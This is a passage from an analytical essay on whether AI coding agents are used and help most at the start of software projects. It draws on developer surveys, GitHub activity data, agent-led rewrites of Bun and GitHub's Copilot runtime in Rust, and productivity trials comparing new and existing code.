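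Debugging and testing can happen early or late in a project, as can the activities in Sergeyuk and colleagues' survey. "Generating code in familiar areas" doesn't identify a stage either, because it could describe work on a part of the codebase that the developer knows well or on a new Python project by someone who has used Python for ten years.

Most of these surveys also count people rather than hours. If 61% of developers use AI for debugging, some may do so once a month and others for hours every day. The percentage therefore doesn't measure the rate of use within a stage or that stage's share of all use. SlashData's question about how much of a task developers hand over comes closer to measuring a rate, but for a task rather than a stage.

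Surveys would be more informative if they distinguished between kinds of coding, rather than offering a single box for "generating code". DORA's *Survey Questions*, from a Google research programme that studies how teams build and deliver software, has separate questions about how much people have relied on AI in the past three months to write new code, modify existing code and maintain legacy code (old code that an organisation still depends on). Comparing one person's answers to all three shows how their reliance on AI differs between kinds of work.

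Even so, developers also write new code for existing projects. When the tool library starts charging late fees in month five, the developer writes new code long after the language, database and hosting company were chosen. A developer who relied heavily on AI for "writing new code" might have used it only for features like this one. To find out, researchers would have to ask when the project began.

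Researchers could answer the question from usage logs, without relying on memory. Baumann and colleagues' collection links agent sessions to the code that developers saved. A researcher who added the date of each project's first commit could compare use in the first month with use in the second year. They would have to check for old programs recently copied into a new repository, since these would look like new projects. They would also need the total amount of work in each period, which the Singapore study lacked.

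### What GitHub's records add

The most extensive records of behaviour come from GitHub. According to *Octoverse* (2026), its annual report on site activity, agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests that developers opened in September 2026, up from 17% in March. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) puts the number of agent-started requests in September at 110 million, about six times as many as in March.

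GitHub's activity totals generally include both public and private repositories, so they cover much commercial work that outside researchers can't see. GitHub says activity picked up around June, as models and agent tools improved and more agents ran on remote servers, but it doesn't single out one cause.

A repository usually contains some code before anyone opens a pull request, so the pull request counts are good evidence that agents do a great deal of work after the first files exist. They are weaker evidence of how old the projects are, because a repository can receive its first pull request on its second day. They also leave out much of what agents do at the very start, because a developer working alone on a prototype often commits changes directly, without a pull request.

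Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, points out that the count of agent-started requests is a minimum, because GitHub can count only the agents it detects. The totals give some reason to think it misses many. If 110 million was slightly over 40% of September's requests, the total that month was roughly 270 million. The March figures imply a total of about 108 million, of which agents started about 18 million. Requests with no detected agent would then have risen from about 90 million to perhaps 150 or 160 million in six months. People may be opening many more requests themselves, but undetected agents are a likelier explanation for at least part of the rise.

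Agents also seem to make fairly broad changes. Rojas reports that about 87% of agent-started requests altered more than one file, compared with 79% of other requests. The figure for agents would probably be lower if they could only add self-contained pieces of code. But altering several files doesn't prove that an agent works well with existing code, since scaffolding a new project creates many files at once. GitHub's counts also don't measure the quality of the changes.

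GitHub also found that, among repositories created during the year, those with a configuration file for an agent averaged eight times as many commits as those without one. Given how much activity followed, developers probably didn't use agents only to set up these projects. However, people are more likely to write such a file for a serious project than for a weekend experiment, and serious projects have more commits anyway. GitHub describes the link as a correlation.

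Robbes and colleagues separated projects by age and found that agents had spread widely in older projects but were much more common in new ones. The first finding can be used to argue that developers use language models throughout a project, and the second that they use them more at the start.

A newer count suggests that many teams now expect to keep using agents. In *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files*, Sharma (2026) searched public GitHub repositories for AGENTS.md, a file of rules that developers write for agents to read before starting work. The number of these files grew about 70-fold between August 2025 and November 2026, or by roughly a third every month. A developer who wants a single prototype has little reason to write lasting rules, though some of the growth may come from teams that already kept similar rules under another file name.

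Agents may not follow rules even when they are written down. Sharma, who has run more than 200 agents at once, has found it difficult to make them keep to the rules in projects they did not build from scratch. This is one programmer's experience, but it is a reason to be careful with all of these counts, because a team may use agents in an old codebase every day and still find them easier to work with in a new one.

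## The argument from early use to influence over technical decisions

Models could influence which technologies developers use even if developers do most of their work with them late in a project. The argument has five steps:

1. Developers use models when they begin projects.
2. The first technical decisions are costly to reverse.
3. Developers often leave those decisions open.
4. The models' defaults differ from what the developers would have chosen.
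5. Models therefore change which technologies developers use.

The first step requires only that a developer is using a model when the choice of database comes up, so it is easier to defend than the view that models help most at the start. Robbes and colleagues found traces of agents in 72% of new GitHub projects, so the first step probably holds for many of them. However, an agent that left traces in a project's third month may not have been in use in the first week.

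### Who makes the argument

People who make this argument usually defend some of its steps and assume the others. Twist and colleagues, for example, start from the premise that developers use models early in a project. They test which technologies models tend to choose, but not how often developers accept those choices.

Ong and Vikati (2026) of Amplifying, a company that studies what coding agents recommend, make a stronger claim. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, they call the agent "a new gatekeeper". When a developer asks it to "add a database", the agent installs the packages, writes the code that uses them and commits the result. They write that "the tool it picks is the tool that ships", and warn software vendors that any product the agent does not pick will be invisible to a growing share of new projects.

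A developer who wants a different database can ask for it, so "gatekeeper" is too strong a word. The claim holds only for developers who leave the choice open, and Ong and Vikati tested only that situation, with 2,430 prompts that named no tools. Their test projects already had a language and framework, so the results cover only later decisions. Amplifying sells private benchmarks to vendors, who are more likely to buy them if they worry about being passed over.

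In *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, Ong explains why the start of a project might matter so much. Claude Code's standing instructions are to use the libraries and follow the patterns already in the project. In a two-year-old codebase, that settles most questions. An empty folder has no libraries or patterns, so the model falls back on what was common in its training data. Ong also describes a loop in which agents recommend a tool that is common in the training data, more developers adopt it, and their code makes the next model more likely to recommend it. Ong acknowledges that Amplifying has not measured the whole loop.

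A year earlier, *AI is Stifling Tech Adoption* (Chidlow, 2025) described how the same loop affects new tools. A model's training data stops at a cutoff date. In February 2025, Anthropic's latest models had a cutoff of April 2024, so their training data included nothing about a framework released in the ten months between. Developers who asked about it got poor help and had a reason to use something older. Fewer people then wrote code with the new framework or articles about it, so later models had less material to train on.

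Chidlow also asked four chatbots, three times each, to create any web app. Claude and ChatGPT used React and Tailwind, a styling toolkit, in all six of their apps. Gemini used plain web code with no framework all three times, and DeepSeek's choices varied. Twelve requests are too few to measure a preference precisely. Claude and ChatGPT also both had a preview window that could run React apps, and Chidlow points to leaked instructions for Claude's preview feature that mention React and Tailwind. Some of the preference may therefore have come from the product rather than the model, in which case the company could change that part without training a new model.

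The essay also describes a kind of influence that the five steps leave out. Chidlow had noticed people choosing technologies because AI tools handled them well. Such a developer names the framework in the first prompt instead of letting the model choose, but the model has still affected the decision.

### The case against

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, had expected agents to push developers towards old and familiar tools. Willison (2026) reports in *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all* that this has not happened to him. He accepts that the worry was justified a couple of years earlier, when models were much more helpful with Python and JavaScript than with less common languages. By March 2026, he was getting excellent results with tools he had only just written, which could not have been in any model's training data. He starts by telling the agent to read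 each tool's help text, and current models can read a lot of documentation before they begin work.

He finds that agents can also work in existing codebases whose libraries are private or very new. They look at how the existing code uses a library, copy the pattern, run the result and correct their mistakes. Some makers of developer tools, including Supabase and Prisma, now publish "skills", sets of instructions that teach agents to use their products. All this weakens the first step in Chidlow's loop, because a model can help with a new framework before the next round of training.

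Willison's experience is a weaker answer to Ong and Vikati. He cites their study and calls the question of what models recommend a separate one, because his post is about what happens after a person has chosen something else. He is also unusual in that he writes his own tools and asks for them by name, so he is less likely than most programmers to accept a default without noticing.

However, overriding a default takes little effort. Conffab's *AI is Stifling Tech Adoption* (2025), a short reply to Chidlow's essay of the same title, agrees that models fall back on common and even outdated practices, but finds that naming the technique you want is usually enough to get a model to use it. Ong similarly tells vendors and teams that one line in a project's rules file can determine which library an agent uses.

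Another objection is that developers relied on defaults long before they had language models. Someone building the tool library's website in 2019 might have followed the first tutorial in their search results, copied a starter template that already included a framework and a test runner, or used whatever their last employer used. Popular tools had more tutorials and more answered questions, which attracted more users. On this view, the model has only replaced the tutorial, and because it was trained on such tutorials, its recommendations will often match what the developer would have found anyway.

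Chidlow concedes that developers have always considered documentation and support, but argues that models greatly amplify this and do it less visibly. The argument has some merit, since a search returns several tutorials by people who disagree, while an agent may install one option without mentioning the others. Models also don't simply reproduce past popularity. Claude Code never picked Redux, a long-established library for managing data in web apps, as its first choice in the 88 relevant answers that Ong and Vikati collected. Researchers therefore have to test each technology separately to find out whether models' defaults differ from developers' own choices.

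### The cost of changing an early decision

The argument also assumes that developers are stuck with their early choices. Programmers have long believed this about the largest choices. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) cites a well-known 2000 essay in which Joel Spolsky called rewriting code from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company can make. His example was Netscape, the maker of an early web browser.

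Many teams never attempted a rewrite, and one reason is that old code contains decisions nobody wrote down anywhere else. *What's in a codebase?* describes the code as the most faithful specification of a product, since users and engineers deal with it every day. Another reason is that the old version keeps changing. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely Orosz describes a typical rewrite that the team expects to take nine months. By then colleagues have added features to the old version, which the team also has to copy, and the job can take two years or more. Both accounts are based on experience rather than measurement.

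Agents have made some rewrites far quicker. Bun is a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, and developers download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, began writing it in 2021 in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. Memory bugs kept appearing, and Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. But Sumner (2026) estimated in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that moving 535,496 lines of Zig by hand would take three engineers about a year, during which they could not fix bugs or add features. He wrote that choosing a language had until recently been "a one-way decision" for a project like Bun.

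In May 2026 he translated the code from Zig to Rust in 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He first spent about three hours working out with the model how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. After that he ran up to 64 agents at once. One agent translated a file, at least two others looked for mistakes, and another round of work fixed what they found. The agents then worked through the compiler errors and failing tests until the whole test suite passed on every platform. The tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for, would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

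The 11 days ended when Sumner merged the new code. Claude Code started using the Rust version in mid-June, and eight weeks after the merge the general release was still only a preview. Sumner reports 19 known regressions (things that worked before the port and then broke), all since fixed, and says the new version fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release.

GitHub's project was about as large but slower. The Copilot runtime, which runs Copilot's agent, was written in TypeScript, and GitHub wanted a version that other programs could embed. Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before agents. GitHub's rewrite produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks, for roughly $120,000 in tokens. According to Engineer's Codex, Toub put his own time at about three weeks and estimated that a whole team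 would once have needed a year or two.

GitHub replaced one component at a time, so it never had to stop work on the old version. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests, and GitHub kept publishing releases throughout. GitHub advertised the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) writes that this is true only "in a narrow sense", because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the runtime to other languages.

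Both companies sell the kind of tool they used, and Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025. Still, people use the new software, so these cases are strong evidence that some large projects can now change their programming language. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted in Willison (2026), goes further. He thinks that Bun could now move to almost any language in a week or two, and that Rust itself has become expendable.

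Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, is much less impressed. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why anyone should trust Bun's tests to catch the faults in a million lines of new code that no person has fully reviewed, when the same tests missed so many bugs in the Zig version. Kelley had fallen out with Sumner over how Bun was built, but the objection is a good one. Passing the tests shows only that the new program behaves like the old one in the cases they cover. The 19 regressions were in behavior that the tests didn't cover thoroughly enough, though by Sumner's figures Bun still has fewer known bugs than before.

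### Whether ordinary teams could do the same

Orosz thinks others can repeat Bun's port if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite and money for tokens. Money is probably the easiest of these to find. Sumner's port cost about 31 cents per line of old code, so porting a 20,000-line service for the tool library would cost roughly $6,000 at the same rate. The cost may not shrink in proportion to the code, but $6,000 is far less than a programmer's annual salary.

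The lack of tests is a bigger obstacle. Bun's suite makes more than a million checks, and because it is written in TypeScript, it could test the Rust version without modification. Few small teams have anything similar. If the tool library's developer has written tests only for the login page, an agent could rewrite the whole service and nobody would know whether reminders still went out on the right day.

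Older companies have further problems. Microsoft advertised a job whose goal was for one engineer to rewrite a million lines of code in a month. Sumner's port was faster than that, at nearly 50,000 lines a day. But van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a system of several million lines within months. One reason, according to Osmani (2026) in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, is that much of what a programmer needs to know about an old system is outside the code, in colleagues' memories and other teams' expectations. An unsupervised agent may therefore produce something that runs but has the wrong design. Anthropic has an incentive to present such projects as easy, yet its guide *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* acknowledges that change management still determines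 how fast they proceed.

Some evidence points the other way. Engineer's Codex reports that a core team of six engineers rebuilt Shopify's Shop app in 12 weeks. A developer interviewed by Huang and colleagues moved a project to React in three days. Teams also no longer have to invent Sumner's method for themselves. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on for Claude Code that works out what an old program does, waits for approval of a plan, and then compares the old and new versions on identical inputs. It also introduces deliberate faults to check that the tests catch them. But companies seldom write about rewrites they abandoned, so the published cases make success look more common than it is.

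Bun's port also changed less than a new architecture would. Sumner deliberately kept the design and translated the code almost line by line, which gave the agents an exact pattern to follow. They would have no such pattern for splitting one program into several, or for replacing a relational database with a document database. Bun also had no stored records, such as bookings, to move. If the tool library changes its database, agents can rewrite the queries in an afternoon, but someone still has to transfer the members' records and decide when to switch over.

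For smaller decisions, a model may make a later change easier. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* examined 163 cases in which Claude Fable 5 wrote a feature from scratch instead of using an outside product. In 53 of them (about a third), the model named a product that could replace its code later, and it typically kept the code behind a small interface to make the swap simple. Amplifying did not report trying the swaps, so they may be harder than they appear from the model's notes.

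The difficulty of reversing a decision therefore now varies even more between teams. Developers who know their code and test it well can undo choices that used to be permanent. Vibe coders are probably the most likely to accept a model's default and the least able to tell whether a rewrite has worked.

Developers need a reason to switch even when switching is easy. Sumner moved Bun because he was losing sleep over its memory bugs. A developer whose framework works well enough has no such motive, so easier switching mainly helps those who are stuck with a bad default.

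### How many projects might change

Suppose, as an invented example, that developers start 100 projects and use a model from the beginning in 80. They leave the choice of framework open in 30% of those 80 projects, or 24. In half of the 24, the model picks a different framework from the one the developer would have chosen. Using a model therefore changes which framework is used in 12 of the 100 projects, and that number depends heavily on the share assumed at each step.

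Other plausible inputs give very different answers:

| Start with a model | Of those, leave the framework open | Of those, get a different framework | Projects changed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 50% | 12 |
| 95% | 30% | 50% | 14 |
| 80% | 60% | 50% | 24 |
| 80% | 10% | 25% | 2 |

Surveys and repository records can give a rough value for the first column. Refining that value matters least, because it is already high, and raising it from 80% to 95% adds only about two projects. For the second column, researchers need the prompts developers wrote, to see whether they named a framework.

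The third column is the hardest to fill because it depends on what a developer would have done without the model, and tests of models' defaults show only what the model would choose. Researchers could ask developers to write down their preferred framework before they open the tool, or randomly assign some of them to start the same project without a model. Random assignment would be more informative, because a developer with no preference would still have ended up with some framework, perhaps from a tutorial.

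The 12 projects are counted at the start, so the difficulty of switching frameworks later affects only how many of them remain different. If developers later moved 4 of the 12 to the framework they would have picked themselves, 8 would still be different.

The calculation also leaves out developers who, as Chidlow noticed, choose a framework because models work well with it. In the example, developers name the framework themselves in 56 of the 80 projects that start with a model. If one in ten of those developers would have named a different framework before AI tools existed, that adds nearly six projects to the 12.

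Finally, a model can change which framework many projects use with little effect on market share. If it moves seven projects from one framework to another and five in the opposite direction, 12 developers end up with a framework they would not have chosen, but the second framework gains only two projects.

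## Whether the gains are larger on new projects than on existing code

Developers have more reason to delegate the start of a project to a model if it saves them more time there than later. Developers in Sonar's survey rated AI much higher for creating new projects than for changing existing code. But these ratings are opinions, and checking them requires measuring how long the work takes or how much gets done.

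### A toy web server and a million lines of code

People often compare two experiments that gave opposite results. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes one of them, run in May and June 2022, when Copilot was still an autocomplete tool. The researchers hired 95 freelance programmers and gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random. Everyone had to write a small web server in JavaScript. It only had to turn the text of a request into the text of a reply, whereas a real web server receives requests for pages over a network and sends back the right files. The researchers supplied a skeleton to fill in and 12 automatic tests, and they paid more for finishing sooner.

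Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 56% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was 21% to 89%. The four slowest people, who each took over 300 minutes, all worked without Copilot, but the result held when the researchers left them out. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

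METR studied very different work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 developers it recruited had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged ten years old and 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

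Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, so AI probably slowed developers down, but the size of the slowdown is very uncertain.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI. They already knew the code very well, and AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complex. The models were unreliable (developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions) and lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. The researchers warn that they had too little data to test each explanation properly, and they consider the result compatible with large gains on small new projects.

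Project stage is only one of many differences between the two experiments:

| | Peng and colleagues | Becker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2022 | 2025 |
| Main tool | Autocomplete | Editor with chat and an agent |
| Developers | Freelancers, 6 years' experience on average | Open-source contributors, typically over 10 years' |
| Task | The same toy program for everyone | Their own bugs and features |
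| Amount of existing code | A skeleton | 1.1 million lines on average |
| Work was finished when | 12 tests passed | The developer was satisfied and had made any changes a reviewer wanted |
| Pay | More for finishing sooner | $150 an hour |
| Change in time with AI | −56% | +19% |

The tasks took roughly two to three hours in both experiments, but almost everything else differed. Familiarity alone might explain much of the gap. Someone who has worked on a program for five years often knows which line to change, so describing the problem to a model can take longer than fixing it. The same person might gain a lot from AI in a million-line program they had never seen, even if that code were just as old.

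The toy server was also an unusually easy case for a model. Becker and colleagues point out that it probably resembles a lot of code in the training data. We can learn little from it about how projects begin, since the researchers had already chosen the language and written the skeleton.

### Direct comparisons of new and existing code

Programmers call work on a new project "greenfield" and work on existing code "brownfield". A Stanford research group compared greenfield and brownfield code within one dataset. Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Will AI Replace Software Engineers*, argues that experiments with greenfield tasks exaggerate AI's value, because models are very good at boilerplate and most software engineering isn't greenfield.

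The researchers needed a measure of output that would work for both kinds of code. Counting commits is misleading because commits vary in size, and some of them only repair what AI has just broken. In the 2025 conference talk *Does AI Actually Boost Developer Productivity?*, Denisov-Blanch describes how they asked panels of 10 to 15 experts to judge code on things such as quality, ease of maintenance and how long it would take to write. The experts largely agreed. The researchers then built a model to predict these judgements and applied it to every commit in companies' private repositories.

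By this measure, AI led developers to deliver about 30% to 40% more code, but they spent part of the gain fixing recent work. The net improvement in productivity was about 15% to 20%. For 136 teams in 27 companies, the talk breaks the gains down as follows:

| | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| New projects | 30–40% | 10–15% |
| Existing code | 15–20% | 0–10% |

Gains were larger on new projects for both simple and complex tasks, which is the best direct support for the view that models help most at the start. But complexity mattered at least as much, since teams gained more from AI on simple tasks in existing code than on complex tasks in new projects. Choosing the architecture of the tool library's service is a complex task at the start of a project, so the 30% to 40% figure may not apply to it.

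A simple average would also overstate the advantage of new projects if they contain more simple tasks. Suppose 70% of the work on new projects is simple, against 30% on existing code. At the middle of each range, the average gains would be about 28% and 9%, a gap of 19 points. If half the work were simple in both cases, the gap would be about 12 points.

Denisov-Blanch presents the figures as rough guidelines. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it on new projects may have differed from those that used it on old ones. AI helped little with less popular programming languages, including COBOL, which is common in old business systems and rare in new ones. COBOL could therefore account for part of the apparently smaller gains on existing code.

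The talk also includes a curve in which AI's benefit falls sharply as a codebase grows from a thousand lines to ten million. The curve was only illustrative, so the conference organiser, AI Engineer, advises treating this relationship as a hypothesis. One reason given for the decline was that models did worse on coding tests as they were given more text, with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, as the example. Agents avoid some of this problem by searching for the relevant files.

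### Whether early gains last

A tool might speed up a project for a while and then slow it down, if the code it writes is hard to work with. He, Miller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Speed at the Cost of Quality* by comparing 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. They dated adoption from when a Cursor settings file first appeared in a project, which was mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They compared how much each group changed over the same months, which removes trends that affected all projects equally.

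In the first month after adoption, developers added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, and commits rose by 55%. In the second month, commits were only 15% higher. After that, neither measure was reliably higher. But warnings from an automatic code checker stayed about 30% higher on average, and a score for how hard the code is to follow stayed about 42% higher.

These results don't show whether AI helps more on new projects than on older ones. The two months with gains were the first two months of using Cursor, and most of the projects already existed by then. Half were at least 17 months old when the researchers collected the data. A project that adopted Cursor in its third year would show the same early peak.

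Code complexity explains only part of the decline. In He and colleagues' statistical model, complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel out Cursor's benefit, but it rose by much less. They suspect that many developers tried Cursor on tasks it did well, such as quick prototypes, became frustrated when they moved on to debugging and existing code, and stopped using it. Projects kept some of the gain in months when developers were still editing Cursor's settings. That fits the explanation, although developers may also be more likely to adjust their tools in busy months.

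Newer evidence suggests that giving agents written instructions reduces the damage to code quality. Koyejo (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, examined 441 repositories and found 28% to 38% more commits after developers adopted agents, whether or not they had written instructions for the agents. Where quality could be compared, complexity rose by 53% in projects without instructions and by 27% in projects with them. Koyejo acknowledges that teams that write instructions may simply be more careful in general.

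Developers don't seem to do less themselves when agents are introduced. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers before and after agents came into use in their repositories. Their coding effort stayed about the same, they tested somewhat more, and their pull request descriptions became 77% longer. Their reviews of other people's code became faster and less detailed, but so did reviews by 228 developers in repositories without agents, so agents were probably not the main cause of that change.

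### Why more code doesn't mean as much more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers from 2022 to 2026. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Together, adopting autocomplete, then an agent that works alongside the developer, and then one that works alone raised commits by 180%. The number of repositories a developer worked in rose by 50%, and the number of published releases by only 30%.

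The MIT Sloan School of Management's summary of the paper, Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, has a heading about AI tools working well "early in software development". Here "early" refers to writing the code for a change, which comes before review and release. A bug fix in a ten-year-old program goes through the same steps. The 50% rise isn't evidence about new projects either, because it covers all the repositories a developer touched, including old ones.

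Companies show a similar pattern. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events from 718 firms and found that assistants and agents both increased coding productivity, but software output did not rise to match because people had become the bottleneck. With agents, reviews took longer and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes.

Code review might also explain why new projects seem to benefit more. When the tool library's developer builds a prototype alone, nobody has to approve it, so the developer keeps all the time the model saves. Two years later, the developer has three colleagues, the library has several hundred members, and each change may wait a day for review. A model could write code equally well in both cases and still speed up the prototype far more. If so, the gain depends mainly on how many people must approve a change,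 and the age of the code matters only because older projects tend to have more reviewers.

Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of the app marketplaces they studied, but that total use of apps in their first three months had not. Some of the extra apps may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a randomised trial outside software. Researchers gave 400 social scientists free access to Claude Code for two months and followed them and a control group for six months. Those with access started 14% more projects that involved data, but they did not submit or post more papers. Anthropic makes Claude Code, so it has little reason to understate the benefits. Six months is a short time in which to finish a paper, and some of the extra projects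 may still produce one.

The same trial shows why researchers should be careful when comparing people who chose to adopt a tool with people who didn't. Social scientists who had already adopted agents on their own produced more research than those who hadn't. If Anthropic had relied on that comparison alone, it might have concluded that agents increase the number of papers. But the first people to adopt a new tool may already be the most productive. Both He et al. and Demirer et al. reduce this problem by matching adopters with similar projects or people, but matching can't account for traits that nobody recorded, such as ambition.

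### Results with newer agents

METR's first trial found a slowdown with AI, but its newer results suggest a speedup. The second experiment began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. For ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a wide confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

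If the newness of the code were the main influence, we would expect the newcomers to have gained more, because METR recruited them from a more varied set of projects, including smaller and newer ones. But the intervals overlap and the groups differed in other ways, so this is only a hint that other factors can outweigh project age. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who was willing to take part. Developers held back some of the tasks best suited to AI, so the real gains were probably larger than those measured.

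Figures from 2026 are much higher but less direct. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher achieves overall. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

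METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the conclusion as a possible doubling of the pace of AI progress at the company. Much of Anthropic's code must belong to existing systems, so gains this large would be hard to explain if agents worked well only on new projects. But agents also make it easy to start small internal tools, and a company-wide total combines the gains on new and existing code.

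Clearer evidence comes from one existing codebase. The research group Epoch AI examined changes to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose code is public. On a small but growing share of their working days, contributors produced changes that were estimated to take an experienced engineer more than 24 hours without AI. Three AI models made the estimates, and all three could be wrong in the same direction. The engineers were also working on a tool they understood unusually well, and familiarity had been a disadvantage for AI in METR's first trial.

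Tests of what models can do alone also show rapid progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's measure of how long a task models can complete, judged by the time it takes a person. According to Newsroom America, the new version adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did less well where success depended on judgement; for example, METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models may therefore be better at fixing well-defined bugs in old code than at deciding what a new service should do, even if they write scaffolding very quickly.

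But the tasks in such tests may favour new code in another way. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) pointed out that all of its tasks at the time were self-contained, while most human projects that last months require collaboration. A self-contained task is more like starting a small project than changing a system that several teams depend on.

*'Serious questions' on AI coding drift as agents miss firms' own code* (Constantin, 2026) reports a finding by the software vendor DesignVerse that unmanaged agents used a company's own existing code less than 60% of the time on legacy systems. DesignVerse has a commercial interest in the problem, but a developer in Huang and colleagues' survey had made much the same complaint a year earlier.

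Models have become considerably more useful on existing code since early 2025, but they have also improved on new code, so the gap between the two could have narrowed or widened. In a hypothetical case where developers' productivity gains rose from 10% to 60% on existing code and from 35% to 150% on new code, the gap would have grown from 25 percentage points to 90. No study has repeated Stanford's comparison with the agents of late 2026.

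### Feeling faster and being faster

Most claims about the early stage rest on what developers say, and developers have misjudged how AI affects their speed, both in advance and in hindsight. Before METR's first trial, they expected AI to cut their task times by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut them by 20%, when it had added 19%. Experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning researchers 38%.

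Participants in the web server experiment underestimated the gain. Those who had used Copilot and those who had only watched a one-minute demonstration both estimated it at 35% on average, so the estimates may have reflected a general impression of Copilot more than personal experience.

Developers in METR's trial were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged how AI would affect the time. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI (a perfect match would be 1). Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be easy to mistake for taking less time. Developers also produced 47% more lines of code, relative to the expected size of the task, when they could use AI. Anyone who judged progress by the amount of code would have seen a gain, even though the tasks took longer.

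Denisov-Blanch reports a related test in which 43 developers ranked their own productivity against that of developers worldwide. They were off by about 30 percentile points, and only about a third placed themselves in the correct quartile, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. The test asked about overall productivity, not the effect of AI, but it is another reason not to treat self-ratings as measurements.

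Developers may overestimate how much time models save them and still be right that models help more at the start of a project. Suppose they report that AI saves 50% of their time on new projects and 30% on existing code. If they overestimate both by 20 points, the true savings are 30% and 10%, and the gap is still 20 points. If they overestimate by 30 points on new projects and 10 on existing code, the true saving is 20% for both, and there is no gap.

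Developers' estimates of how much time AI saves may be less accurate on new projects. A developer who has fixed fifty bugs in the same program has some idea of how long the next one should take, but few developers starting a prototype have built the same one before. A working page also appears within minutes, while the problems caused by a bad design may not appear for months. But METR's developers badly misjudged AI's effect in code they had known for years, so experience doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. Nobody has measured the error separately for new and existing code.

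### The experiment nobody has run

To settle the question, researchers would have to give the same developers the same tools on new and existing code, and decide at random when they could use AI. They would then compare the time AI saves on new code with the time it saves on existing code.

The tasks would need to be as similar as possible. One group could build a small booking service from scratch, and another could add the same booking feature to a service that already has logins, payments and two years of members' records. Some developers should work on an existing program they know and others on one they have never seen, to separate the effect of the code's age from the effect of familiarity with it. Researchers would also need to vary the complexity of the tasks, because it mattered so much in Stanford's data.

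Such a trial would have to be large. Estimating the difference between two savings takes about four times as many tasks as estimating one saving with the same precision, because each saving is estimated from half the data and both errors add to the error in the difference. METR's first trial used 246 tasks and had a confidence interval 37 percentage points wide. Estimating the gap between new and existing code that precisely would take about 1,000 tasks, if task times varied as much.

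It would also be hard to find developers willing to do half of them without AI. METR is considering running shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and going back to tasks that its researchers set. Set tasks would suit this comparison well, because developers could no longer hold back the ones they didn't want to do without AI.

The researchers should also ask other developers to change the new programs some months later. If the author saves ten hours on the prototype but the next developer loses fifteen, a trial that ends when the first version works will record only the ten hours saved.

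## How many technical decisions developers leave to the model

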